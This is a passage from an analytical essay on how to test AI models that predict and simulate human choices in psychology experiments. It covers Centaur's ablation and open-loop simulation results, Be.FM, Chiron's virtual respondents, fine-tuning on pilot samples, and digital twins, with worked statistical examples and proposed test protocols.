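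With history only, Centaur's mean R over the 27 experiments is about −0.24 and its median is +0.24. In nine experiments it keeps at least half of its advantage over guessing. With the content masked, the median is about 0.48. Five experiments pull the mean below zero in both conditions. Without them, the mean is about 0.39 with history only and 0.47 with the content masked. Using history alone, Centaur beats the published cognitive model in eight of the 26 experiments that have one. Xie and Zhu's finding therefore extends well beyond the tasks they chose, but history alone is nearly useless in other tasks, including several on learning categories.

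Three of the five very negative experiments are two-step tasks, and the measure is unfair for these tasks. In the 2016 version, people see one of two pairs of spaceships, so each choice is between two keys. The masked prompt no longer identifies the pair, and its opening sentence lists all four keys. A model that spread its probability evenly over those four would score ln 4 = 1.39, but Oh and Gobet set chance at ln 2 = 0.69. Centaur's score of 1.23 with history only is worse than guessing between two keys but better than guessing among four. Some of its apparent collapse therefore occurs because the prompt omits which keys were available.

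Even when a person's earlier choices are enough to predict her next one, using them isn't always an objectionable shortcut. She may have pressed S twice because she likes that lottery, so her earlier presses are real evidence of her preferences. Relying on them becomes a problem when the model has to predict her response to a lottery she has not yet seen.

### When the altered text misleads the model

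A predictor left with no useful information should give each option equal probability and get an R of 0. Lower values must therefore have a cause other than the missing information, such as a wrong count of the available keys or unfamiliar text. The training transcripts gave points as numbers, so a model may treat "some points" as an actual outcome.

Oh and Gobet found four experiments in which a prompt with more information gave clearly worse predictions. In the Iowa gambling task, where people draw cards from four decks, R was 0.63 without instructions and 0.87 when the content was masked as well. They suggest that models may misinterpret full trials when the instructions are missing, or mistake placeholders for real values. They argue that these reversals don't weaken the overall pattern. But the reversals show that a drop in R reflects both the value of the missing information and the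 confusion caused by the edit.

Training a second model on the masked transcripts would separate the effect of missing content from the effect of unfamiliar text. Suppose a model trained on complete prompts scores 0.45 on them and 0.80 on masked prompts, where lower is better, while a model trained on masked prompts scores 0.50 on masked prompts. Then the missing content accounts for only about 0.05 of the increase, and the other 0.30 comes from giving the first model text it had not learned to handle. Oh and Gobet changed only the test prompts, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

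### Shuffling the order of trials

A model that uses the content of every trial could still be influenced by the order of the trials when that order is irrelevant. Oh and Gobet tested for this on two experiments. For each prediction, they shuffled the participant's earlier trials 50 times and measured how much the model's probabilities varied.

In the odd-one-out task, 768 people each judged a series of randomly chosen sets of three objects, with no feedback. Earlier sets don't affect which set comes next, and the fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed when the earlier sets were shuffled. In the other experiment, 1,295 people chose between earlier and later payments, and the computer adjusted each offer according to the previous answer. Shuffling breaks the link between each answer and the next offer, and it changed the models' predictions, as Oh and Gobet expected.

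The odd-one-out result is good evidence that the models were not simply repeating recent keys in that task. It is weaker evidence that they used the earlier trials properly, since a model that ignored those trials would also pass the test. Even though the experimenters made the sets independent, participants may get tired or favour one key for a while, so their responses may not be independent. The best predictor of such people would be somewhat sensitive to order.

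The result for delayed payments does little to settle the dispute. A model that only repeated the last key would also change its predictions after shuffling, because a different key would often come last. Shuffling every trial except the last would rule out that explanation.

### Simulated participants with a known rule

With real participants, nobody knows how much the rewards influenced each choice. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) therefore used artificial participants that followed a known rule. They played 200 rounds on four slot machines whose payoffs drifted over time. In one version, they learned only from rewards and picked the machine with the highest learned value, apart from a small amount of random choice.

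Xie fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these sessions with a procedure like Centaur's. The model scored 0.392 when the text included rewards. Another copy, trained and tested without rewards in the text, scored 0.475, while guessing scores 1.386. By Oh and Gobet's formula, the second copy kept 92% of the first copy's advantage over guessing, even though only rewards and chance guided the participants. It could still predict well from past choices because rewards had shaped them. Someone who keeps returning to a machine has probably been winning on it.

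Xie then left the first copy unchanged and replaced each participant's past rewards with another participant's. This raised the score by 2.07 for the rule that had generated the choices, but by only 0.19 for Llama. A researcher who saw only the Llama figure might wrongly conclude that the participants cared little about rewards.

Altering information can also worsen predictions when that information had no influence on people's choices. In a version where rewards had no influence on the participants' choices, deleting them from the text still worsened a small transformer's score by 0.257. In a separate group of simulated participants, even the effect on the true rule's score depended on how the rewards were altered. Replacing them with another person's rewards worsened the score by 2.06, but setting every reward to 50 worsened it by only 1.04. The size of a drop in performance is therefore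 a poor measure of how much people relied on the altered information.

More accurate models did not always respond more faithfully to changes in their input. When participants' choices depended only on rewards, a simple reward-learning model predicted worse than Llama (0.556 against 0.392, where lower is better), but its probabilities changed more like those of the true rule when the rewards changed. In a second task, with payoffs arranged on a grid, Llama did better on both measures. Xie used only one Llama training run per condition, and the artificial rules are much simpler than people, so these results don't show which kind of model to prefer. They do clearly show that a small drop doesn't always mean people ignored the missing information.

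### A test protocol

A researcher who wants to know what a fitted model relies on could proceed as follows.

1. List what participants saw and what should affect their choices, then select the experiments before looking at any scores. Include some in which past choices should be of little use.
2. Fit simple models that use only past choices. Xie used four: how often people choose each option, how often they repeat the last choice, which choice tends to follow which, and how often they return to a choice made several trials earlier. If the language model barely beats these, its good score needs no deeper explanation.
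3. Remove instructions, stimuli, feedback and past choices separately as well as together. Keep the currently available keys in every prompt, so that the model and the chance baseline refer to the same options.
4. Make each change in more than one way, for example by deleting the rewards, masking them and substituting another participant's. A result that appears with only one of these may come from the wording.
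5. Train a second model on the altered transcripts to find out how much prediction is possible without the missing information.
6. Change the content as well as removing it. If the sure payment falls from 3 points to 2 while the past choices stay the same, the probability of choosing it should fall. Data from people who face the changed problem can show by how much.
7. Run the same tests on simulated participants whose rule is known, and compare the model's change in probabilities with the rule's. Passing this check doesn't establish how real people choose, but failing it is a good reason not to draw conclusions about them from the test.
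8. Report the raw scores for every experiment, along with the median and the mean.

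## Testing behaviour when the model acts alone

Removing the payoffs from a prompt shows whether a model needs them to predict a person's next choice, but not whether it could complete the experiment without that person. One-step prediction uses the participant's real earlier choices, while open-loop simulation replaces them with the model's own. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) describes a Centaur experiment in this second way, with each step adding the model's output to an initial text. An odd early choice can therefore affect the rest of the session.

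### A rule that predicts well but never learns

Suppose people choose between two slot machines. One pays out on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and halfway through the session the machines swap. One participant repeats her last choice on 90% of trials. A rule that always gives her last choice a probability of 0.9 has an average score (lower is better) of

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325

which is far better than the 0.693 for guessing. When the same rule plays alone, it starts on a random machine and changes every ten trials on average, whatever the rewards, so it never notices the swap.

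The participant may instead stay after every win and change machines after 31% of her losses. She would then also repeat her choice about 90% of the time, but she would mostly choose the better machine and soon find it again after the swap.

| Rule | Average score | On the better machine just before the swap | On the better machine ten trials after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
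| Repeat with probability 0.9 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| The participant's own rule | 0.20 | 80% | 79% |

The repetition rule makes about three-quarters of the possible improvement on guessing, yet in simulation it does no better than a guesser.

Perfect prediction would guarantee perfect simulation. The probability of a whole series of choices is the product of the probabilities of each one, given the choices and outcomes before it:

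P(c₁, …, c_T) = Πₜ P(cₜ | earlier choices and outcomes)

A model that had all these probabilities right would produce sessions just like people's. If its simulated sessions differ from people's, its predictions must be wrong for some histories. But people may rarely produce those histories, in which case the errors hardly affect the average score. For example, few people stay with a machine that has just lost fifteen times in twenty, so the training data contain few examples of what someone would do next. A model whose own choices lead to this situation may keep choosing the losing machine.

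### Centaur's own simulations

Binz and colleagues describe open-loop simulation as a much stronger test than prediction, and they ran it on three experiments.

In the horizon task, people play many short games with two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four choices of each game, and the person then makes either one free choice or six. Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 for both. A statistical test supported the conclusion that the averages differ by less than three points (p = 0.02). The three-point margin is generous because it is about one standard deviation. With enough runs, a model could pass the test while earning nearly as much as someone who outperforms five out of six participants.

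Binz and colleagues also estimated an information bonus, which measures how much a player favours the machine they know less about. Centaur's bonus was similar to people's, whereas many language models do not explore in this way.

Binz and colleagues used a simulation of the two-step task to look at differences between participants. Each spaceship in this task usually flies to one planet but occasionally lands on the other. Suppose spaceship V, which usually goes to planet M, lands on planet S this time, and the player finds treasure there. A "model-free" learner takes V again because that choice led to treasure. A "model-based" learner takes the other spaceship because it is more likely to return to S. Some people learn mainly in one of these ways and others mix them. Centaur's simulated runs showed the same range, with two peaks in the distribution of learning styles. Every run used the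 same model, so the differences probably arose from chance events early in the session, after which Centaur tended to make choices that fit its earlier ones.

In the last experiment, participants predict how other players will act in four economic games. Some players are people, and others are artificial agents with matched statistics. Centaur predicted the human players with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with 35%, and participants in the original study showed the same kind of gap. If each prediction is between two moves, 35% is worse than guessing. This result is stronger evidence that Centaur behaves like people than its points total in the horizon task, because a system that was simply good at games could match people's earnings but would not be expected to share their difficulty with artificial players.

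### Simulations by other researchers

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues tested Centaur on prediction and simulation in three tasks. They sampled each choice from the model's probabilities. Always taking the most probable option would have removed the variation between runs, and a rule that favours repeating the last choice would have stayed on its first machine forever.

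#### Reversal learning

This task has the same payoffs as the example above, with the swap at trial 50. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did. But in 32 simulated runs, it shifted only weakly on average towards the newly better machine, and the size of the shift varied a lot. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing one machine after it had stopped paying. In others, it chose each machine about half the time, as if at random. Llama's simulated sessions showed a more normal reversal.

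The sessions used as the standard did not come from people. Namazova and colleagues generated them with a Rescorla–Wagner model, a simple learning rule that keeps a value V for each machine and updates it after every choice:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate, which they set to 0.5. Each machine starts with a value of 0.5. If a reward counts as 1 and no reward as 0, a win on the first machine raises its value to 0.75, and a loss on the next trial lowers it to 0.375. The probability of choosing that machine is

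1 / (1 + exp(−2.5(V₁ − V₂)))

which is 0.65 after the win and 0.42 after the loss. This artificial learner therefore reacts strongly to a single disappointment. Real people might change machines more slowly, and they would then also look worse than Llama by this standard. A run that stays on the losing machine to the end is harder to excuse, but some participants may do that too. The paper illustrates the failures with selected runs, so it is hard to tell how common they were.

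The comparison with Llama also doesn't isolate the effect of training on human choices. Namazova and colleagues used the version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions, while Centaur started from the version without that training. The difference in behaviour between Centaur and Llama could therefore come from either kind of training.

#### The horizon task

People explore more when they have six free choices left than when they have one, because they have more time to use what they learn. They also pick the better machine more often as a long game goes on. Namazova and colleagues found neither pattern in Centaur's simulated games, although Centaur had trained on this task and predicted people's choices about as well as a cognitive model did.

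The prediction result is less certain than the simulation result. The prediction test used 25 of the original study's 31 participants to fit the cognitive model and the other six for testing. Six people are too few to distinguish two models with similar scores, and some of the six may have been in Centaur's training data. The simulations used the games that all 31 participants had played.

#### Card sorting

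The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test was not in Centaur's training data. Participants match each card to one of four key cards: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses or four blue balls. They must work out from feedback whether to match by colour, shape or number, and the rule occasionally changes without warning. For example, a card with three red stars matches the triangle by colour, the green stars by shape and the crosses by number. If someone picks the green stars and the feedback is "REPEAT", the rule must be shape, so a card with three red balls should go with the blue balls.

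Psychologists call it a perseveration error when a player keeps a rule after the feedback "SWITCH", and a set-loss error when a player drops a rule after "REPEAT". Centaur made substantially more of both errors than people did and was less accurate overall.

A cognitive model designed for this test did better than Centaur at both prediction and simulation. This is partly because Namazova and colleagues had fitted it to data from 80% of the 375 participants, while Centaur had never seen the task. But that advantage can't explain why Centaur made more errors than people. The format might explain some of the extra errors, since participants saw pictures of the cards and Centaur read descriptions. This is the clearest failure of the three tasks because Centaur was compared with human data and made the kind of errors the test was designed to measure.

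### How both horizon results can be right

Binz and colleagues reported human-like behaviour in the horizon task, and Namazova and colleagues reported the opposite. Much of the conflict may come from their measuring different things, because two players can earn the same total while exploring differently.

Suppose one machine pays 58 points on average and the other pays 50. Ann and Ben both pick the better machine 70% of the time in games with one free choice. In games with six, Ann explores at first, picking the better machine 50% of the time on her first free choice, then 60%, then 70%, and 80% on each of the last three. Ben picks it 70% of the time throughout. Both average 55.6 points per choice in both kinds of game, so a test that compares only their points would find no difference. But Ann shows the human pattern, because she gives up some reward early in long games and improves later,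 while Ben plays every game the same way.

This explains the points total but not the information bonus, which does measure exploration. Centaur may favour the less familiar machine about as much as people do on average, but not favour it more when the game is longer. Its average bonus would then be close to people's even without the horizon effect. The share of better choices also depends on how accurately a player estimates the payoffs and how randomly they choose, so Centaur's share can differ from people's even when the information bonus matches. Researchers could settle this by calculating both measures from the same simulated games, separately for games with one free choice and with six.

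The result of Binz and colleagues may be good enough for someone who only wants to know roughly how many points participants will earn. But the horizon task is meant to study how exploration changes with the time available, so a researcher planning a new version would need a model that shows this change.

### Do extreme prompts test what was claimed?

Other critics gave Centaur tasks that no person could do. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, O'Grady (2025) reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story for *Science*. People can usually remember about seven. Bowers also told O'Grady that prompts could make Centaur respond in 1 millisecond in a reaction-time test. In the abstract of *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues give no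 figures, but they describe "wildly implausible behaviour" under simple experimental changes or absurd instructions, which they blame on the model's lack of basic human constraints.

The memory result is easy to explain, because participants have to recall the digits from memory, while Centaur still has the whole list in its prompt when it answers. It can produce human-like forgetting only if it has learned, from the transcripts, where people make mistakes. Psych-101 does include a digit-span experiment, but such experiments normally stop once the list is too long for the participant to recall, so the model would have no examples of people failing at 256 digits.

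Asking Centaur to repeat 256 digits is a fair test of Binz and colleagues' claim that it can predict and simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". The request is easy to express, and the test needs no new participants because everyone knows that people can't do it.

The 1-millisecond result is less relevant to the evidence in their paper. Binz and colleagues never asked Centaur to state a response time. They used Hick's law, by which people respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose, and measured the uncertainty by the entropy of the model's choice probabilities:

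H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Two options at 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.693, and options at 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.325, so the law predicts a slower response to the first pair. A regression fitted to nearly 4 million recorded response times explained 87% of the variation with Centaur's entropies, compared with 75% with Llama's and 77% with those of the cognitive models. These percentages include stable differences that the regression fitted separately, such as some people being faster than others. A response time that Centaur types when prompted doesn't affect this result, but it does count against the broader claim about simulating people in any experiment, since a person told to respond within a millisecond would fail and a good simulation would show that.

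Neither result shows that Centaur is unreliable with ordinary lists or instructions. But extreme prompts still matter for one use that Binz and colleagues suggest, searching for the experimental designs with the largest effects before recruiting anyone. Such a search would tend to pick designs whose effects the model overestimates, and these probably differ from the experiments it was trained on.

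More moderate tests of extrapolation would be more useful to most researchers. Oh and Gobet list Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) among the critics who worry that these models exploit statistical shortcuts. A shortcut that works within the range of the training data may fail just outside it. If the longest list in training had nine digits, researchers could test the model on lists of 12 and 15. People can still attempt lists of that length, so researchers can compare the model's mistakes with theirs, including which positions they forget and which digits they swap.

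### Choosing signature effects before simulating

A signature effect is a pattern that an experiment was designed to reveal, such as the change of machine after a swap or the extra exploration in longer games. Researchers should choose the effects and how to calculate them before they look at any simulations. Any two sets of sessions will be alike in some ways and different in others, so someone who chooses the measures afterwards can nearly always report either a success or a failure.

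It is usually best to start with a measure of the original study's main finding. For the reversal task, this could be the share of choices that go to the newly better machine between ten and twenty trials after the swap. For the horizon task, it could be how much more often people try the less familiar machine on their first free choice when five more choices follow than when none do.

Next, researchers can simulate a few simple rules, such as guessing or repeating the last choice. If one of these rules reproduces the effect, the effect is a poor test of the model. Earnings in a game where both machines pay about the same would fail this check, because every rule earns about the same amount. Researchers should also run a cognitive model known to produce the effect through the same program, since a mistake in the code or the feedback could explain a missing effect.

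The margin for calling a result human-like should depend on the size of the effect in people. If people pick the unfamiliar machine 20 percentage points more often in long games, a researcher might accept an effect of 15 to 25 points in the model. With a fixed margin of 20 points, a model that showed no effect would pass. It also helps to include a change that makes no difference to people, such as new labels for the machines, because a model that reacts to every change would otherwise pass many of the tests.

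### How many runs to inspect

Averages can hide a split between runs that adapt and runs that don't. Suppose 80% of runs adapt to the swap and then choose the old machine 20% of the time, while the other 20% of runs never leave it. The old machine's average share of choices is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, which on a graph of averages looks as though every simulated participant had adapted a little too weakly. Plotting each run separately shows the split, and the researcher can then check whether a similar share of people get stuck.

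A researcher needs more runs to find rarer behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in a share s of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The 32 runs of the reversal task were therefore enough to find a common failure. If none of the 32 had failed, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 9%. Estimating how often a failure occurs takes more runs than finding it. If 20 of 100 runs fail, the 95% interval is roughly 12% to 28%, and halving the interval's width takes about 400 runs.

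Each run should have its own random seed and newly drawn payoffs, unless the aim is to replay the exact games that particular people faced. If runs share the same payoffs, an unusual series of wins could affect them all in the same way.

Running the model more times can't make up for a small human sample. With 31 people, 31 runs and a standard deviation of 2.9 points in both groups, the difference in average reward is uncertain by about 1.4 points either way. Increasing the number of runs to 1,000 only reduces this to about 1.0 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 31 people. After a few hundred runs, recruiting more participants improves the comparison much more than adding runs.

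## Matching populations, groups and individuals

Testing more people gives a more precise average, but the average can't show how consistent each person is. In the example of 100 people choosing between a sure 3 points and an 80% chance of 4, a 60% share for the sure option could come from 60 people who always take it and 40 who never do, or from everyone taking it 60% of the time.

Asking everyone twice separates the cases. People with fixed preferences give the same answer both times. If each person instead has a 60% chance of taking the sure option on every occasion, 48% of them will give two different answers (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). In general, if the average chance is m and people's chances have a variance of v, the expected share who change their answer is

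2[m(1 − m) − v]

Researchers know m from the overall share, so they can work out v from the number of people who change.

| Population | Overall share taking the sure option | Variance between people | Share who change their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes it 60% of the time | 60% | 0 | 48% |
| 60 people take it 90% of the time, 40 take it 15% | 60% | 0.135 | 21% |
| 60 people always take it, 40 never do | 60% | 0.24 | 0% |

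The formula assumes that the first choice has no effect on the second. People tend to repeat key presses and may remember what they answered, so they can look more consistent than their preferences are. Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving time between the choices and swapping the keys.

The distinction matters when a simulated person answers more than one question. If a model gives the sure option a probability of 0.6 and researchers draw each answer separately, 48% of the simulated people will switch answers when asked the same question twice, even if no real person would.

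### Why accuracy for individuals and fit to the population can conflict

In a population where 60 people always choose the sure option and 40 never do, a model with no information about any individual is right for 60% of people if it always predicts the sure option. If it instead predicts the sure option for a random 60% of people, it reproduces the split in the population but is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

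Researchers often measure distributional alignment with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one set of answers would have to change to match the other. In the table, the sure option counts as 1 and the risky one as 0.

| Method of prediction | Right about individuals | Wasserstein distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the sure option | 60% | 0.4 |
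| Predict the sure option for a random 60% | 52% | 0 |
| Use each person's known preference | 100% | 0 |

Without personal information, the most accurate way to predict individuals' choices is to predict the majority's choice for everyone, which leaves out the minority entirely. Predicting the minority's choice for some people includes the minority but produces more mistakes about individuals. A model can both match the population and predict individuals well only if it has information that distinguishes one person from another.

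A model that fits the whole population well can also be wrong about groups within it. Suppose 70% of younger people and 50% of older people take the sure option, and the groups are equally large. A model that predicts 60% for both groups matches the overall share, and so does a model that predicts 50% for younger people and 70% for older people.

### Models trained on population data

Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) built Be.FM, a family of models meant to cover both levels, by fine-tuning two versions of Llama 3.1 on almost 69,000 people's play in economic games, personality questionnaires from 17,667 people, and summaries of 2,703 economics articles. They then sampled 1,000 answers per game from the models and compared them with human play.

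In the dictator game, where one player decides how much money to share, the larger Be.FM's answers were closer to the human answers than those of the Llama model it started from (a Wasserstein distance of 6.14 against 25.94). They were also closer in the public goods game, where players decide how much to put into a shared pot (3.38 against 11.34). Be.FM did slightly worse than Llama at predicting who accepts an unequal split. The human answers came from the same platform as the training data, so these results mainly show that Be.FM had learned how people play familiar games.

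The personality results illustrate the conflict between the two levels. The task was to predict people's scores from their age, race and gender.

| Model | Wasserstein distance | Correlation with people's scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be.FM 70B | 1.68 | 0.128 | 7.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.06 | 0.029 | 7.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.52 | 0.034 | 6.85 |

Be.FM matched the spread of scores far better than the other two models, but its average error for individuals was the largest. Age, race and gender may be weak predictors of personality, so the low correlation isn't necessarily a failure of training.

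*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) compared 20 models on 12 tasks and found the same tension. General-purpose models predicted population averages more accurately, but their answers varied too little. Models trained on behavioural data kept more of the variety but were often worse at predicting individuals. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 ranked highly overall.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned a successor, Be.FM-1.5, on diverse behavioural data and found that both kinds of score could improve together. Both can improve because several tasks provide personal information, such as a player's moves in earlier rounds or answers to other questions. But the benchmark's games come from the same platform as Be.FM's original training data, and its survey is also a Big Five personality test, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the model predicts other kinds of behaviour.

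Kolluri and colleagues found a similar conflict when they trained their Socrates models on 210 social science experiments. Training by contrasting answers matched individuals better, while training by imitation matched the spread of answers better. Their approach needs each participant's own answers, which are unavailable for many published experiments.

### Chiron's virtual respondents

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) built Chiron by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model, on three tasks at once: measuring psychological traits, predicting individuals' answers and simulating groups of participants. For the third task, they had 63 experiments whose published results included averages, standard deviations and treatment effects, but no individual answers, so they invented participants to make up for the missing data.

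They started from a stored collection of answers that various language models had given to the same experiments. A program then turned these into virtual respondents in three steps:

1. It chose how often to use each stored respondent, so that the group came as close as possible to the published statistics without any change to the answers.
2. Where the language models had given too few extreme answers to reach the human spread, it edited as few answers as it could until the average and standard deviation matched.
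3. It adjusted the experimental conditions together, so that the differences between them also matched the published effects.

The finished groups reproduced the published effect sizes with an average error of 0.012. All virtual respondents in a condition share one prompt but have different answers, so, as with the 100 people and the lottery, the model minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the group.

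#### How well the simulated effects match

Ye and colleagues tested Chiron on 15 studies held out of training. Its effects went in the same direction as the human effects in 38 of 42 cases (90.5%), while those of the four comparison models did so in 33 to 35. Chiron's average error in effect size was 0.224, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Effect size here means Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions' averages divided by the standard deviation within them. If people rate a job offer 4.5 on average in one condition and 4.0 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect size is 0.33. A model that gets both averages right but has a standard deviation of 0.3 produces an effect size of 1.67. The error of 1.33 arises entirely because the model's answers vary too little.

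Much of Chiron's advantage may therefore come from restoring the spread of answers. The Qwen model it started from had an error of 0.798, already well below those of the three general models, whose larger errors Ye and colleagues attribute to heavier post-training. Chiron's training then cut the Qwen model's error by 72%. A further check would be to widen the spread of the general models' answers by one common factor, estimated on the 63 training studies. If Chiron still had a lower error, that would be better evidence that it predicts the effects of particular treatments.

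Chiron was no better than the other models at predicting which results would be statistically significant. Based on the published counts, it predicted 34 of 53 tests correctly, and the others predicted 32 to 36. But the other models predicted an effect in almost every test, so they identified 29 to 31 of the real effects and only 2 to 5 of the cases without one. Chiron identified 20 real effects and 14 cases without one. Someone using Chiron to choose experiments would have fewer false leads but miss more real effects.

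The held-out studies may also have been less new than they seem. Judging by their labels, 8 of the 15 came from articles that also supplied a training study. Experiments in the same article often share materials and questions, so a stricter test would keep whole articles out of training.

#### What published averages leave out

Suppose an article reports that 60 of 100 people trusted a company and that 60 of the 100 bought its product. The number who did both could be anything from 20 to 60. If it was 60, all the buyers trusted the company. If it was 20, people who trusted the company were less likely to buy than those who didn't. Virtual respondents can match both published figures perfectly in either case.

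When an article doesn't report how two answers are related, the relation among the virtual respondents in Chiron's training data comes from the stored answers of language models and from the program's edits. A researcher who used Chiron to study whether trust leads people to buy might therefore partly be measuring how trust and buying were related in older language models' answers.

The same applies to any group difference that an article doesn't report. If a treatment works on younger people but not on older ones, the average effect for everyone can't show this. An average and a standard deviation also don't fully determine how answers are distributed. On a scale from 1 to 7, an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 could describe a group split evenly between 2 and 6, or one with answers spread across the whole scale.

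Ye and colleagues recommend checking scientific conclusions with real participants. When a conclusion is about how answers relate to each other, researchers need data from real participants even to find out whether the simulation is roughly right.

### Fine-tuning on a pilot sample

A small pilot study records how each person's answers relate to one another. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning on data from such a study is enough to make a model's simulated participants realistic.

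In one experiment, 929 American adults played robbers choosing between two beaches with treasure. A queen announced where she had placed new security, but she might be lying. Participants estimated the chances that the security was at one beach, the other or both. They then robbed one of the beaches or gave up. The eight treatment groups differed in the announcement and in how much the queen valued each treasure.

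Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data from a quarter of the people in one, four or all eight groups. They picked these people either at random or in equal numbers from each ethnic group, as far as the data allowed. In the original study, regressions on beliefs, treasure values and choices gave 13 statistically significant coefficients and 9 non-significant ones. The table shows how many of the 13 each simulation recovered with the right sign, and how many of the 9 it wrongly made significant.

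| People used for fine-tuning | Different combinations of beliefs | Recovered coefficients | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group (about 30 people), random | 374 | 0 of 13 | 1 of 9 |
| One group, balanced | 244 | 5 of 13 | 5 of 9 |
| Four groups, random | 291 | 9 of 13 | 4 of 9 |
| Four groups, balanced | 278 | 10 of 13 | 3 of 9 |
| Eight groups, random | 308 | 7 of 13 | 4 of 9 |
| Eight groups, balanced | 338 | 9 of 13 | 6 of 9 |

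Real participants gave 340 different combinations of beliefs, while GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning gave only 19. Fine-tuning on data from about 30 people was enough to remove most of this uniformity. Fine-tuning also at least halved the distance between the simulated and human distributions of beliefs.

Fine-tuning also made the relationship between the models' beliefs and actions more like people's. Untuned GPT-4.1 almost always robbed the beach it considered more likely to be protected. People did this 24.7% of the time, and the models trained on all eight groups did it 23.8% and 24.4% of the time.

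Yet the model with the most varied answers recovered none of the 13 coefficients. Even random answers can be varied, but a regression depends on which beliefs go with which choices. Even the best model had three false positives, so an analyst relying on its data would have reported effects that the human data did not support.

These counts should be compared with a human benchmark, because a new sample of real people wouldn't reproduce all 13 significant results either. Comparing random halves of the original sample would give some idea of how many to expect. Wang and colleagues based each row on a single fine-tuned model, and more training data didn't always help, which suggests that chance affected the results. They think such models are most useful for planning experiments, for example for choosing treatments or estimating how many participants a study needs.

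### What personal details add

Persona prompting is an easier way to make simulated people differ. Binz and colleagues tested it on Psych-201 by putting a short interview before each transcript, with questions such as "What is your age?" and the participant's answers. The interview also covered gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results when these were available.

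This made almost no difference to how well the models predicted individuals. The effect ranged from d = −0.02, a slight loss, to d = 0.02, a slight gain. It was just as small in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour.

One reason may be that real group differences are often little help in predicting what a particular person will do. Suppose 55% of younger people and 45% of older people take the sure option, with equal numbers of each. Knowing everyone's age lowers the best possible average negative log-likelihood only from 0.693 to 0.688. A ten-point gap would interest a psychologist, but it barely improves predictions for individuals. The transcripts also contain each person's earlier choices, which may already provide most of the information that age would add.

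The result therefore doesn't show that persona prompting is useless for comparing groups. It also covers only models that had not been trained to use such details. Training on Psych-201's personal data might teach a model how age or nationality relates to choices, but where that relation is weak, it can improve predictions about individuals only slightly.

#### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model that has extensive information about one real person and answers on that person's behalf. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions on topics including personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. In 19 new studies, 1,784 people and their twins answered the same questions, covering 164 outcomes such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

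| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so even random answers score well. Hundreds of personal answers barely improved accuracy over 14 demographic facts, but they did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins' answers rank people in the right order.

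Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Each twin is wrong by one point whether the twins answer 3 and 3 or 3 and 5, but the second pair of answers puts the two people in the right order. This could be useful to a company that wants to know which customers are more likely to buy, although with a correlation of 0.197 many customers would still be in the wrong order.

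The twins also resembled one another too closely, with answers that varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from people's answers, but by only 0.175 from those GPT-4.1 gave without any personal information. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including one fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers, and found at best modest performance. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT, possibly because Centaur was built on an older Llama model or because the format was unfamiliar.

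Well-known experiments can make twins seem more accurate than they are. The twins showed a strong effect in a well-known test of whether people stick with a preselected option, but not in a newly designed test of the same tendency. GPT-4.1's pretraining data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment, so the model could reproduce the published result without predicting how the participants would behave.

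#### When personal information helps more

A study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere found a much larger benefit. They interviewed 54 people and asked models to predict their answers about healthcare, public surveillance and housing. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), the interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%. The best model reached 68.6%. When people answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 85.7% of the time, so the models were still well short of the best one could expect.

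The interviews were probably closer to the test questions than the general questionnaires used to build Peng and colleagues' twins. Longer interviews did not always improve accuracy, which fell from 61.8% to 59.0% on new situations for one Qwen model. GPT-4o was only 49.4% accurate at predicting whether a person would change their view on healthcare, but when it predicted a change, it usually got the direction right.

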